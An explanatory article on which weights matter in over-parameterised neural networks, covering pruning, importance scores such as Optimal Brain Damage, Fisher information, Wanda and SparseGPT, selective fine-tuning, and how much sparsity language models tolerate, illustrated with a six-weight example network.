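# Which weights matter in an over-parameterised neural network, and which should change when it is updated

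## What does it mean for a neural network to have more weights than it needs?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, multiplies and adds them in several stages, and outputs numbers, such as a score for every possible label or next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs are good enough.

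Large language models have billions of weights, and many networks keep most of their performance after engineers delete a large share of their weights. Some researchers conclude that only some weights matter, and that only some should change when a model is updated. Whether they are right depends on what "matter" means, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to write out.

### A network with six weights

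Take two inputs, two neurons (A and B) and one output. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The output multiplies each neuron's value by a further weight and adds. Four weights lead into the neurons and two lead out, so there are six. (Most real networks also add a constant to each sum, which makes no difference to the argument.)

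Suppose A's incoming weights are 1 and 0.5, B's are 1 and −1, and the outgoing weights are 2 for A and 3 for B. For the input (1, 2), A's sum is 1×1 + 2×0.5 = 2. B's sum is 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1, so B outputs zero. The network's output is 2×2 + 3×0 = 4.

A stage of this kind is called a layer. The weights leading into it form a weight matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (Denil, Shakibi and colleagues, 2013) writes a layer as h = g(vW), where v is the list of inputs, W is the weight matrix, h is the list of neuron values and g is the rule applied to each sum (here, the rule that turns negative sums into zero). Large models stack many layers, with far bigger matrices.

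Suppose the right answer for (1, 2) is 5. The loss measures how wrong the output is, for instance by the squared error, (4 − 5)² = 1. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The slopes are −4 and −8 for A's incoming weights and −4 for its outgoing weight. They are zero for all three of B's weights, because B is switched off on this input. A training step subtracts a small multiple of its slope, say 0.01 times, from each weight. A's weights become 1.04, 0.58 and 2.04, the output rises to about 4.49 and the loss falls to 0.26. Training repeats this step over many examples.

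### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

Researchers use "over-parameterised" for two conditions that need not go together. One is having enough weights to fit the training data exactly. In the usual version, given in *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), the weights outnumber the data points, so there are generally infinitely many settings that reproduce every training answer. The little network, with six weights and a single example, is in that position. Networks with this much room can fit all their training data even when the labels are random, as *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound* (2019) notes, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the network has found a pattern. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of over-parameterisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) lists three in common use, and notes that simply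 counting weights has a weakness, because the same set of functions can sometimes be described with different numbers of them.

The other condition is a surplus of weights, meaning that the finished network would do its task as well with fewer. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) argues for a definition of this sort, in which a model is over-parameterised if it can still reach near-zero training loss after losing some of its parameters. Its example is a straight line that separates two groups of points. The line fits its training data perfectly, but it has only a few coefficients and may need them all, so an exact fit does not imply a surplus.

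Language models can have too few weights to store their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, where the only thing to learn is the strings themselves, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. They mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the 3.6 bits hold at that size, the model has room for roughly one five-hundredth of a bit per token, too little to hold its training text verbatim. Its ratio of tokens to weights is not unusual. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected figures for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 training tokens per weight among dense models with 1 to 10 billion weights. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025)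 similarly describes language modelling as under-parameterised, because there are more skills to learn than dimensions to hold them, which makes the skills interfere with one another.

Yet language models, too, can lose many weights and still perform well. The two facts are compatible because the smaller model only has to score about as well as the original on some set of tests, which is a weaker requirement than Yousefzadeh's near-zero loss. A model can be too small to fit everything in its training text and still contain weights that barely affect its scores on those tests. Whether a weight is surplus therefore depends on the task and on how much loss of performance is acceptable.

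### Pruning, sparsity and masks

Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero, or deleting whole neurons, layers or attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text). Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. A dense model is one that has not been pruned.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that records which weights to keep. Multiplying the weights by the mask deletes those marked zero. A pruning method needs to score each weight's importance to fill in the mask, and the simplest score is the weight's size. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for keeping the larger weights as mᵢ = 1 if |θᵢ| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise, where θᵢ is the weight and τ is a threshold that produces the desired sparsity. In the six-weight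 network, a threshold of 0.75 deletes only the weight of 0.5, for a sparsity of one sixth, and the output for (1, 2) drops from 4 to 2. Deleting the largest weight instead, the 3 leading out of B, would have left that output unchanged.

Masks can also restrict training. If each training step multiplies its changes by a mask, the weights marked zero stay frozen at their old values while the others change. Freezing differs from pruning because a frozen weight still contributes to the output.

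### Four conditions behind "unneeded"

When a network still performs well after a weight is removed, that weight may have been idle, duplicated elsewhere, needed only for rare inputs, or harmful. The network's performance after the removal often does not show which.

An idle weight has no effect on the output for any input. If B's outgoing weight is set to zero, nothing B computes reaches the output, so B's incoming weights can be removed too. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) calls a unit "prunable" if removing it leaves the network's output about the same, and idle units are the clearest example.

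Casper and colleagues call a unit redundant when its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer, and they show by construction that a unit can be redundant without being prunable. The same construction works in the small network if B is replaced with a second copy of A and the two copies have outgoing weights of 51 and −49. Together they behave like one neuron with an outgoing weight of 2, so one copy is superfluous. But deleting the second copy raises the output for (1, 2) from 4 to 102 unless the remaining copy's weight is first reset to 2. Trained networks differ in which kind of surplus they develop. In one set of image classifiers, changing only the method of choosing random starting weights shifted the surplus in wide networks from prunable units towards redundant ones.

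Tests that remove one thing at a time miss more ordinary duplicates. In a small language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that disabling a single unit changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread each feature over many units. Removing duplicates together exposes them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a pair of units whose joint removal did more damage than the sum of their separate removals. The opposite pattern is harder to interpret. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that removing related features together from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, had less effect than the sum of removing them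 separately. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper calls this redundancy too, but if the features were true spare copies, the last removal should do the most damage. Here a third removal added almost nothing, which would also fit features that depend on one another along a single path.

Weights can also be duplicated in a looser sense, where some can be predicted from others. In their best case, Denil and colleagues could predict more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest without losing accuracy. In a neuron that takes an image patch as input, the weights for neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a few of them can be used to predict the others. The predicted weights still affect the neuron's output, so calculating them from the rest is not the same as setting them to zero.

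In its original form, B is needed only for some inputs. It contributes nothing on (1, 2) but supplies 3 of the output's 8 on (2, 1). If inputs like (2, 1) are one in a thousand, deleting B will hardly change the average score. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reported this effect in image classifiers, where pruning barely changed overall accuracy but hurt predictions on rare kinds of example. Khalid and colleagues tested for it in medical images with four pruning methods. In their chest X-ray collection, the most common class had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. Rarer classes generally first lost a fifth of their average precision (a measure of how well the model picks out a class) at lower sparsity than more common ones.

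Finally, a weight can be harmful, meaning the network scores better without it. If the right answer for (2, 1) were 5 instead of 8, deleting B would remove the error. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that strongly influence a model's most confident answers and removed some of them from one layer. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 44.90% to 49.68%, while removing random neurons generally gave no improvement. Ali and colleagues think these neurons had helped on the training data but led to wrong answers on the new task. Likewise, whether B is harmful or essential depends on which answer is right, so we can't tell from its weights alone.

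### How a model changes after its first training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a much smaller set of example answers, often from one field such as medicine. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

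A model in use may receive data unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. In *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Tian and Lyu (2024) report that an unadapted image classifier misclassified 9.3% of images with altered brightness and 72.3% of images with heavy random noise. Further training can correct some of these errors, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data. In *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization*, Wan and Zhao (2026) attribute forgetting to new data that is too narrow. Medical text, for example, does not involve most of what a model learned in pretraining, so the loss on that text does not prevent a training step from overwriting it.

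### Three claims, and the gap between them

Research on updating models often makes three claims in quick succession. The concentration claim is that a minority of weights accounts for most of a network's performance. The harm claim is that some of the other weights make the network worse. The selective-update claim is that an update should therefore change only a chosen subset of weights.

Tian and Lyu's introduction contains all three claims. They credit the ones about concentration and harm to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, and then, "inspired by this", assume that a small set of crucial weights holds knowledge shared across tasks and needs protection from indiscriminate updates. They are right to call this an assumption. Liu and colleagues trained sparse networks from scratch, periodically swapping which weights were active. One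 such network matched its dense counterpart with 98% of its weights at zero, which is good evidence that a trained network can work with few weights. Some sparse networks even beat dense ones, but a separately trained network's higher score does not show that particular weights inside the dense one were harming it. The experiments are, if anything, evidence against confining change to a fixed subset, because the sparse networks whose active set never changed had the lowest accuracy. However, those networks were trained from scratch, and a pretrained model may behave differently.

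The concentration claim is not enough to determine which weights to train, because it has been used to support both freezing the important weights and training only those. Wan and Zhao score each weight by the average size of its gradient on general text, freeze the high scorers and train the rest, and they report gains over their baselines. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), who want to lock models against unauthorised use, also start from the observation that a few weights largely determine behaviour, but they confine every update to those few. They report accuracy equal to or better than training all the weights. *NeuroAda* (2025) likewise trains corrections only to the largest incoming weights of each neuron.

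Removal importance, sensitivity and trainability do not determine one another. Removal importance is how much performance falls when a weight is set to zero. Sensitivity is how much the output or loss responds to a slight change in the weight. Trainability is a property of a set of weights, and is how much the model can improve when training changes only that set. If B's outgoing weight in the six-weight network is zero, its removal importance is also zero, because removing it changes nothing. The output for (2, 1) is still sensitive to it, because B is active for that input and any increase in the weight raises the output by the same amount. Suppose new data require an output of 8 for (2, 1), where the network now gives 5. Raising B's outgoing weight to 3 fixes the error and leaves the output for (1, 2) at 4. Raising A's outgoing weight to 3.2 also fixes the error, but changes the output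 for (1, 2) from 4 to 6.4. B's outgoing weight is therefore the best one to train here, even though a pruning method would remove it.

The conclusion reverses with different new data. If every correct answer doubles, the network only needs A's outgoing weight to change from 2 to 4. Changing B's outgoing weight can't help with (1, 2), because B is off there. Freezing A because it is important would then block the change the network needs. Testing the selective-update claim therefore requires separate experiments that train different subsets of equal size on the same new data, include a random subset for comparison, and measure both what the model gains and what it forgets.

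## How is the importance of a single weight measured?

The most direct way to measure a weight's importance is to set it to zero, run the network on some examples and see how much the loss rises. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a weight's "saliency" this way, but noted that measuring it directly would be "prohibitively laborious". A model with 3 billion weights would need 3 billion runs through the examples, one for each weight, and these would not measure the effect of deleting several weights together. Most importance scores estimate the rise in loss with less computation.

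Direct removal is more practical for larger parts, because a network has fewer of them. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, used it on filters, which are groups of weights that each respond to one pattern in an image. The first layer of one small classifier had 16 filters, few enough to try all 65,536 combinations of deletions. When only a few filters were removed, this exhaustive search was not significantly better than deleting the filter whose removal did the least harm, measuring the rest again and repeating. Each extra filter doubles the number of combinations, so an exhaustive search is impractical for a large network.

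### Estimates from slope and curvature

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute value, |w|, which takes no data and almost no computation. Pruning sets a weight to zero, so removing a small weight changes it only slightly. But even a slight change can raise the loss substantially if the loss is very sensitive to that weight.

Calculus gives a better estimate. If each weight wᵢ changes by an amount δᵢ, the loss E changes by approximately

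ΔE ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (the last sum over pairs with i ≠ j).

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how fast that slope changes as weight i changes. The cross term hᵢⱼ is how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The matrix of all the h values is the Hessian. Deleting weight i means setting δᵢ = −wᵢ.

Le Cun and colleagues' method, Optimal Brain Damage, simplifies this by assuming that training has finished, which makes the slopes zero, and by dropping the cross terms and everything beyond the curvature. This gives each weight a score of ½hᵢᵢwᵢ², and computing the scores takes about as much computation as a gradient. They tested the method on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of this score raised the training loss much less than deleting them in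 order of size, and deleting them at random raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The scores of the deleted weights added up to roughly the true rise in loss until about 30% of the weights had been deleted. After that, the sum underestimated the rise, partly because the missing cross terms had begun to matter.

Molchanov and colleagues keep the slope instead. Their first-order score is (gᵢwᵢ)², which takes little extra computation during training because the gradient is already computed. In a fully trained network the average slope is close to zero, so averaging the gradients over all the data before squaring would make the scores close to zero too. They therefore square on each small batch of examples and then average. On large image classifiers, the filter rankings from their scores had a correlation of over 93% with those from an estimate of the true importance. Because of the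 squaring, a filter whose deletion would lower the loss gets the same score as one whose deletion would raise it by the same amount.

### Why importance belongs to sets of weights

Dropping the cross terms can make the estimate badly wrong, even with two weights. For example, the loss 0.5(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Deleting either weight alone raises the loss to 0.5, but changing the other weight to 2 brings it back to zero. Deleting both weights raises the loss to 2, which is twice the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone.

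Suppose the loss is instead 0.5(w₁ − w₂)², with both weights at 1. Deleting either weight still raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting both leaves it unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5 under both losses, since the curvature is 1 in every case. The cross term is +1 when the loss depends on the sum of the weights and −1 when it depends on their difference. Including it gives the correct increase in loss from deleting both weights, which is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 for the sum and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 for the difference. The importance of a weight therefore depends on which other weights are deleted with it and which of the remaining weights can be readjusted.

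In the early 1990s Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, built readjustment into the score. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, estimates how much the loss rises when one weight goes to zero and all the others move to compensate as well as they can. The score for weight q is

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's own entry on the diagonal of the inverse Hessian. A companion formula gives the new values of the other weights.

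The Hessian in the two-weight example has no inverse because the two weights are perfectly interchangeable. In such cases, Hassibi and Stork's procedure adds a small constant to the diagonal. With a constant of 0.0001, the score for either weight under the sum loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.0001, and the formula changes the remaining weight to 1.9999. Under the difference loss, the score is the same, but the formula changes the remaining weight to 0.0001, so it is nearly removed as well.

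Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or" (the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task without further training, and the other two networks could not relearn it. From other starting points, magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes picked a suitable weight, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. But a nine-weight network has very few spare weights, so deleting the wrong one does more damage than it would in a large model.

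The same problem affects groups of filters, which many pruning methods score by adding up the filters' individual scores. This assumes that the filters are independent, but *OrthoReg* (2020) points out that filters within a layer are highly correlated. Deleting a few filters at a time and rescoring the rest partly solves the problem. Molchanov and colleagues usually remove about 2% of the original filters at a time, because they found that a filter's contribution changes as pruning goes on.

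### Sensitivity and Fisher information

Sensitivity concerns small changes to a weight, and deletion is often a large one. The usual measure of sensitivity is the Fisher information. For a model that gives probabilities p(y|x) to possible answers y for an input x, the diagonal Fisher information of weight i is

Fᵢ = the average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²,

taken over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities. If the weight moves by a small δ, the model's output probabilities shift by about ½Fᵢδ², measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another).

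Fisher information can mislead about the effect of removing a weight, as the six-weight network from the previous section shows. If the network's output is treated as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, Fᵢ is the squared slope of the output with respect to weight i. Neuron B is off on the input (1, 2), so small changes to its incoming weights don't change the output, and their Fisher information on that input is zero. But deleting B's incoming weight of −1 raises its sum from −1 to 1, switches it on and changes the output from 4 to 7.

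Fisher information can also overstate a weight's importance. If B's outgoing weight is zero, deleting that weight changes nothing, yet its Fisher information on the input (2, 1) is still 1. Using ½Fᵢwᵢ² as the score corrects this by including the weight's size. It does not help with the switched-off neuron, because the slope at the weight's present value does not show what happens at values further away.

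Many papers use the name "Fisher" for the empirical Fisher, which replaces answers drawn from the model with the correct answers in the training data. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that the empirical Fisher takes almost no extra computation for anyone already computing gradients, but that it generally lacks the true Fisher's link to the Hessian. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that this is because training labels are not samples from the model's predictions. The empirical Fisher is therefore not an estimate of the true one, and the two agree only if the model's probabilities are close to those that produced the data.

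The true and empirical Fisher information differ greatly in the two-weight example, where the output is w₁ + w₂ = 2 and the correct answer is 2. The true Fisher information of each weight is 1, the same as the curvature. The empirical version multiplies this by the squared error, which is zero, so both weights look completely insensitive. If the correct answer were 5, the squared error and the empirical Fisher would both be 9, while the true Fisher and the curvature would still be 1. A high empirical score can therefore reflect the model's errors on those examples rather than the weight's sensitivity. This matters for methods that use Fisher information to protect old knowledge. Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have reimplemented one of the best known of these methods with the empirical version.

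### Scores for language models

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is 9 billion billion entries for a model with 3 billion weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids this by pruning each layer separately and trying to preserve that layer's output instead of the final loss. It minimises the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after pruning.

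For this error, the Hessian H depends only on the layer's input matrix, X. It equals XXᵀ (up to a constant factor) and is the same for every neuron in the layer. Deleting weight m increases the error by w_m²/[H⁻¹]_mm after the neuron's other weights have readjusted. This is Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula without the factor of one half. To save time, SparseGPT limits which weights can readjust, and it can prune a model with 175 billion weights in under 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

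Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, drop the readjustment altogether. Their score, Wanda, is

S = |w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the input that the weight multiplies (the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens in a sample of text). The inputs matter because language models above roughly 6 billion weights have a few internal values about 100 times larger than the typical one. A small weight attached to such a value can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere.

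In the six-weight network, neuron A's outgoing weight is 2 and neuron B's is 3. On the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), A produces 2 and 2.5, while B produces 0 and 1. Wanda therefore gives A's weight a score of 2 × √(2² + 2.5²) ≈ 6.4 and B's a score of 3 × √(0² + 1²) = 3, so the smaller weight scores higher.

| | A's outgoing weight | B's outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2 | 3 |
| Wanda | 6.4 | 3 |
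| Total squared change in output if deleted | 41 | 9 |
| The same, if the other outgoing weight readjusts | 16 | 3.5 |

Magnitude pruning would delete A's weight and Wanda would delete B's, which is the better choice here. The squared Wanda scores equal the errors in the third row. As Sun and colleagues point out, Wanda amounts to Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's own output as the target. The last row uses the SparseGPT formula with full readjustment. Its errors are lower because A and B are both active on (2, 1), so adjusting either weight can partly make up for deleting the other.

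The scores also differ in what they need:

| Score | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | None | Reading the weights |
| Direct removal | Examples with correct answers | One run through the examples per weight or part |
| First-order Taylor | Examples with correct answers | The gradients from ordinary training |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Examples with correct answers | About the same as a gradient |
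| Optimal Brain Surgeon | Examples with correct answers | Inverting a table with one row per weight |
| True Fisher | Inputs only | Gradients for answers drawn from the model |
| Empirical Fisher | Examples with correct answers | The gradients from ordinary training |
| Wanda | Inputs only | One run through the sample |
| SparseGPT | Inputs only | One run, plus inverting a smaller table for each layer |

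Sun and colleagues used three of these methods to delete half the weights in the main layers of LLaMA-7B. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 5.68. Magnitude pruning raised it to 17.29, SparseGPT to 7.22 and Wanda to 7.26. On LLaMA-65B, SparseGPT and Wanda both gave 4.57 and magnitude pruning gave 5.90. Computing the scores for LLaMA-65B took 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT and 5.6 seconds with Wanda.

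Much of magnitude pruning's disadvantage comes from which weights it ranks together, rather than from the score itself. It normally ranks all the weights in a layer together. When Sun and colleagues ranked only weights that share the same input, magnitude's perplexity on LLaMA-7B fell from 17.29 to 8.86. Wanda's and SparseGPT's scores also gave 8.86 under that rule, because all three scores put weights that share an input in the same order. Wanda did best with a separate ranking for the weights leading into each neuron.

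Readjusting the surviving weights matters more as pruning becomes more severe. On LLaMA-7B, it did not improve Wanda's perplexity at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it cut perplexity from 84.5 to 29.65, which is still very poor. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that an AI agent found while debugging a different pruning method. It adjusts the surviving weights to restore the balance of activity across the rows and columns of each weight matrix. In tests mostly at 60% sparsity, it lowered perplexity by 18–50% on models with 125 million to 9 billion weights, after pruning with Wanda or a similar score called RIA. The same weights were deleted with or without the correction, so the measured damage came partly from leaving the surviving weights unchanged.

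Some newer scores use the gradient again. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information to Wanda's score, following GBLM, an earlier score that had already benefited from doing so.

### Two tests from 2026

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) study the score −wᵢgᵢ, the first-order estimate of how much the loss will rise if weight i is set to zero. This is Molchanov and colleagues' score before squaring. Datta and colleagues prove that it gives the change in loss when a weight grows or shrinks by a small percentage. The proof does not cover deletion, because that is a 100% reduction.

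One study deleted the weights with the most extreme scores from LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, then tested the models on programming, mathematics and common sense. In LLaMA3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did less damage.

Performance collapsed when either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring weights were deleted. The second result counts against the score as an estimate of the effect of removal, because the lowest scores are negative, and a negative score predicts that deletion will lower the loss. The score was good at locating weights with a large effect but unreliable about the direction of that effect. Interactions among the 1,500 deletions may explain some of this, since the score treats each weight separately.

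Datta and colleagues also tested several scores by storing most of a model's weights in 4 bits each and keeping the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups in 16 bits. This task is closer to sensitivity than deleting weights is, because storing a weight in fewer bits changes it slightly. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved an average of 35.2% of programming problems with weight-adjusted gradients, 34.8% with Optimal Brain Surgeon's score, 29.7% with magnitude and 29.2% with a random choice. The gap between the top two is smaller than the variation between runs. On Gemma3-12B, all the averages were between 52.3% and 53.6%, so the choice of score hardly mattered.

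In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) return to direct removal, but they remove attention heads instead of single weights. They switch off one head at a time and record the average rise in loss on a set of reasoning problems. They convert the results into factors from 1 to 10 and multiply each weight's size by the factor for its head. For feed-forward weights, which belong to no head, they use the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

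The table gives accuracy in per cent on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). In each pair the head-based score comes first and Wanda second.

| Sparsity | Llama-3-8B GSM8K | Llama-3-8B StrategyQA | Llama-3-8B ARC | Mistral-7B GSM8K | Mistral-7B StrategyQA | Mistral-7B ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
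| 10% | 71.5 / 59.5 | 65.5 / 65.0 | 74.2 / 68.7 | 45.7 / 46.4 | 65.3 / 65.1 | 34.2 / 34.0 |
| 20% | 65.4 / 72.1 | 63.1 / 60.5 | 70.8 / 43.9 | 44.4 / 43.6 | 64.8 / 63.8 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 51.7 | 30.1 / 8.5 | 27.3 / 11.5 | 53.0 / 49.5 | 52.6 / 44.7 |

The head-based score does better in most of these comparisons, and much better when Llama is tested on science questions at 20% sparsity. At 50% sparsity, however, it severely damages Llama's general language modelling, giving a perplexity of 428 compared with 56 for Wanda. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to the crude treatment of the feed-forward layers.

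The tests count only a final line in the required format, so accuracy probably reflects formatting as well as reasoning, which makes some results hard to interpret. With Wanda, Llama did better at mathematics after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. Mistral answered more science questions correctly at 50% sparsity than at 10% under both methods. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions should get about half right, so Llama's score of 6.9% suggests that it had mostly stopped giving readable answers.

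The comparison also changes both how weights are scored and which weights are ranked together. The head-based method ranks weights across the whole model, so it can remove more from some layers than others, whereas standard Wanda removes the same share from every neuron. Sheth and colleagues did not test plain magnitude with a model-wide ranking, which would have shown how much the head measurements contributed.

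### How far rankings depend on the data

Every score except magnitude depends on the calibration data, the examples used to compute it. In the six-weight network, A's outgoing weight had a higher Wanda score than B's on the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1). On the input (1, −1), A produces 0.5 and B produces 2, so A's weight scores 1 and B's scores 6.

The amount of calibration data has little effect on Wanda. Pruning half of LLaMA-7B gave a perplexity of 7.26 with 128 passages of text and 7.66 with one. Using few passages hurt SparseGPT's results more. Sun and colleagues suggest that the size of each input is easier to estimate than a full inverse Hessian, which also requires the relationships between inputs. Head removal is a noisier measure, because switching off a head occasionally causes a huge loss on a few examples. Sheth and colleagues therefore measure each head on several separate subsets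 and take the median. They report that using three subsets instead of one made the rankings noticeably more stable.

The kind of data seems to matter more, at least for particular skills. When Sheth and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems, perplexity stayed similar but accuracy on mathematics and science questions tended to fall, especially at 20% sparsity. They give no figures for this comparison. Datta and colleagues found that each layer's average score varied with the task. The most extreme scores were more consistent, and in Gemma3-12B most of them were in the last layers on all three tasks examined, though they may not have belonged to the same weights each time.

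## How many weights can be removed from a trained network?

How many weights can be removed depends mainly on which parts of the network are removed and whether it is retrained afterwards. With retraining, image classifiers have kept their accuracy after losing 80 to 90% of their weights. Language models that aren't retrained can often lose 30 to 50% of their individual weights before their scores fall sharply, but they tolerate far less when whole neurons or layers are removed. In one model with 7 billion weights, removing a single weight ruined the output.

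### Early results from image classifiers

The highest early figure, 95%, was reported by Denil and colleagues in 2013 and is the share of weights they predicted from the others rather than deleted. They wrote each weight matrix W as a product UV, fixed U in advance and trained only V. V holds a small sample of each neuron's incoming weights, and U is used to predict the rest. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits had a layer with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, which gives 392,000 weights. If only 39 weights per neuron are trained, the layer has 19,500 trained weights, or 5% of the total. The saving varied between networks. A classifier of small colour photographs lost almost no accuracy when 25% of its weights were trained and the rest were predicted.

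In the following years, researchers deleted 80 to 90% of the weights in many image classifiers with little or no loss of accuracy. They usually deleted the smallest weights, retrained the rest and repeated the process. These figures depend on the retraining, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

### Language models pruned in one step

Repeatedly training a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so researchers often prune language models in a single step. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest weights and defined a model's "essential sparsity" as the level beyond which slightly more pruning puts its score over 1% below the unpruned model's. In a range of image and language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, they could remove roughly 30 to 50% of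 the weights before performance dropped sharply. This limit depended on the task, and it was not necessarily higher for larger models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller version of BERT could lose about 60% of its weights before the drop, while OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many weights, could lose only about 40%.

Jaiswal and colleagues chose which weights to remove without retraining, but they fine-tuned the remaining weights on each task before testing, so their description of this as pruning without retraining is true only of the first step. They gave the dense models the same fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fair, but it measures how well a pruned model can learn a task rather than how well it works without further training. The exception was Vicuna-7B, a chat model they tested on MMLU exam questions with no further training. They could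 also remove a large fraction of its weights before its scores dropped significantly.

Perplexity shows the damage building up more gradually. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares eleven published pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, without retraining:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| 10% | 5.81 | 5.70 | 5.68 |
| 20% | 6.02 | 5.82 | 5.73 |
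| 30% | 6.67 | 6.00 | 5.85 |
| 40% | 8.59 | 6.39 | 6.18 |

With the best method, removing 20% of the weights raises perplexity by less than 1%, and removing 40% raises it by about 9%. The last column shows no obvious point where pruning starts to do harm, so a threshold such as "40%" partly reflects how much damage the experimenter is willing to accept. At 50% sparsity, the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.4% to 56.1% with RIA, a pruning score similar to Wanda, and to 48.2% with magnitude pruning.

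These thresholds do not carry over to every model. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned the much smaller Gemma 3 1B. Its perplexity rose from 64 to 94 when they deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, and to 333 at 30%. Wanda did even worse, giving 286 at 20%. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size, only went from 17.7 to 20.9 when it lost 30% of its weights to Wanda. (All these figures are on the high side, probably because the models saw only 256 tokens of context.)

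Above 50% sparsity, even larger models deteriorate quickly. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity rose sharply beyond 60% sparsity with methods that leave the surviving weights unchanged. SparseGPT, which adjusts those weights, performed better, but removing 95% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights with it resulted in a perplexity of 5,619, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026).

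### What retraining changes

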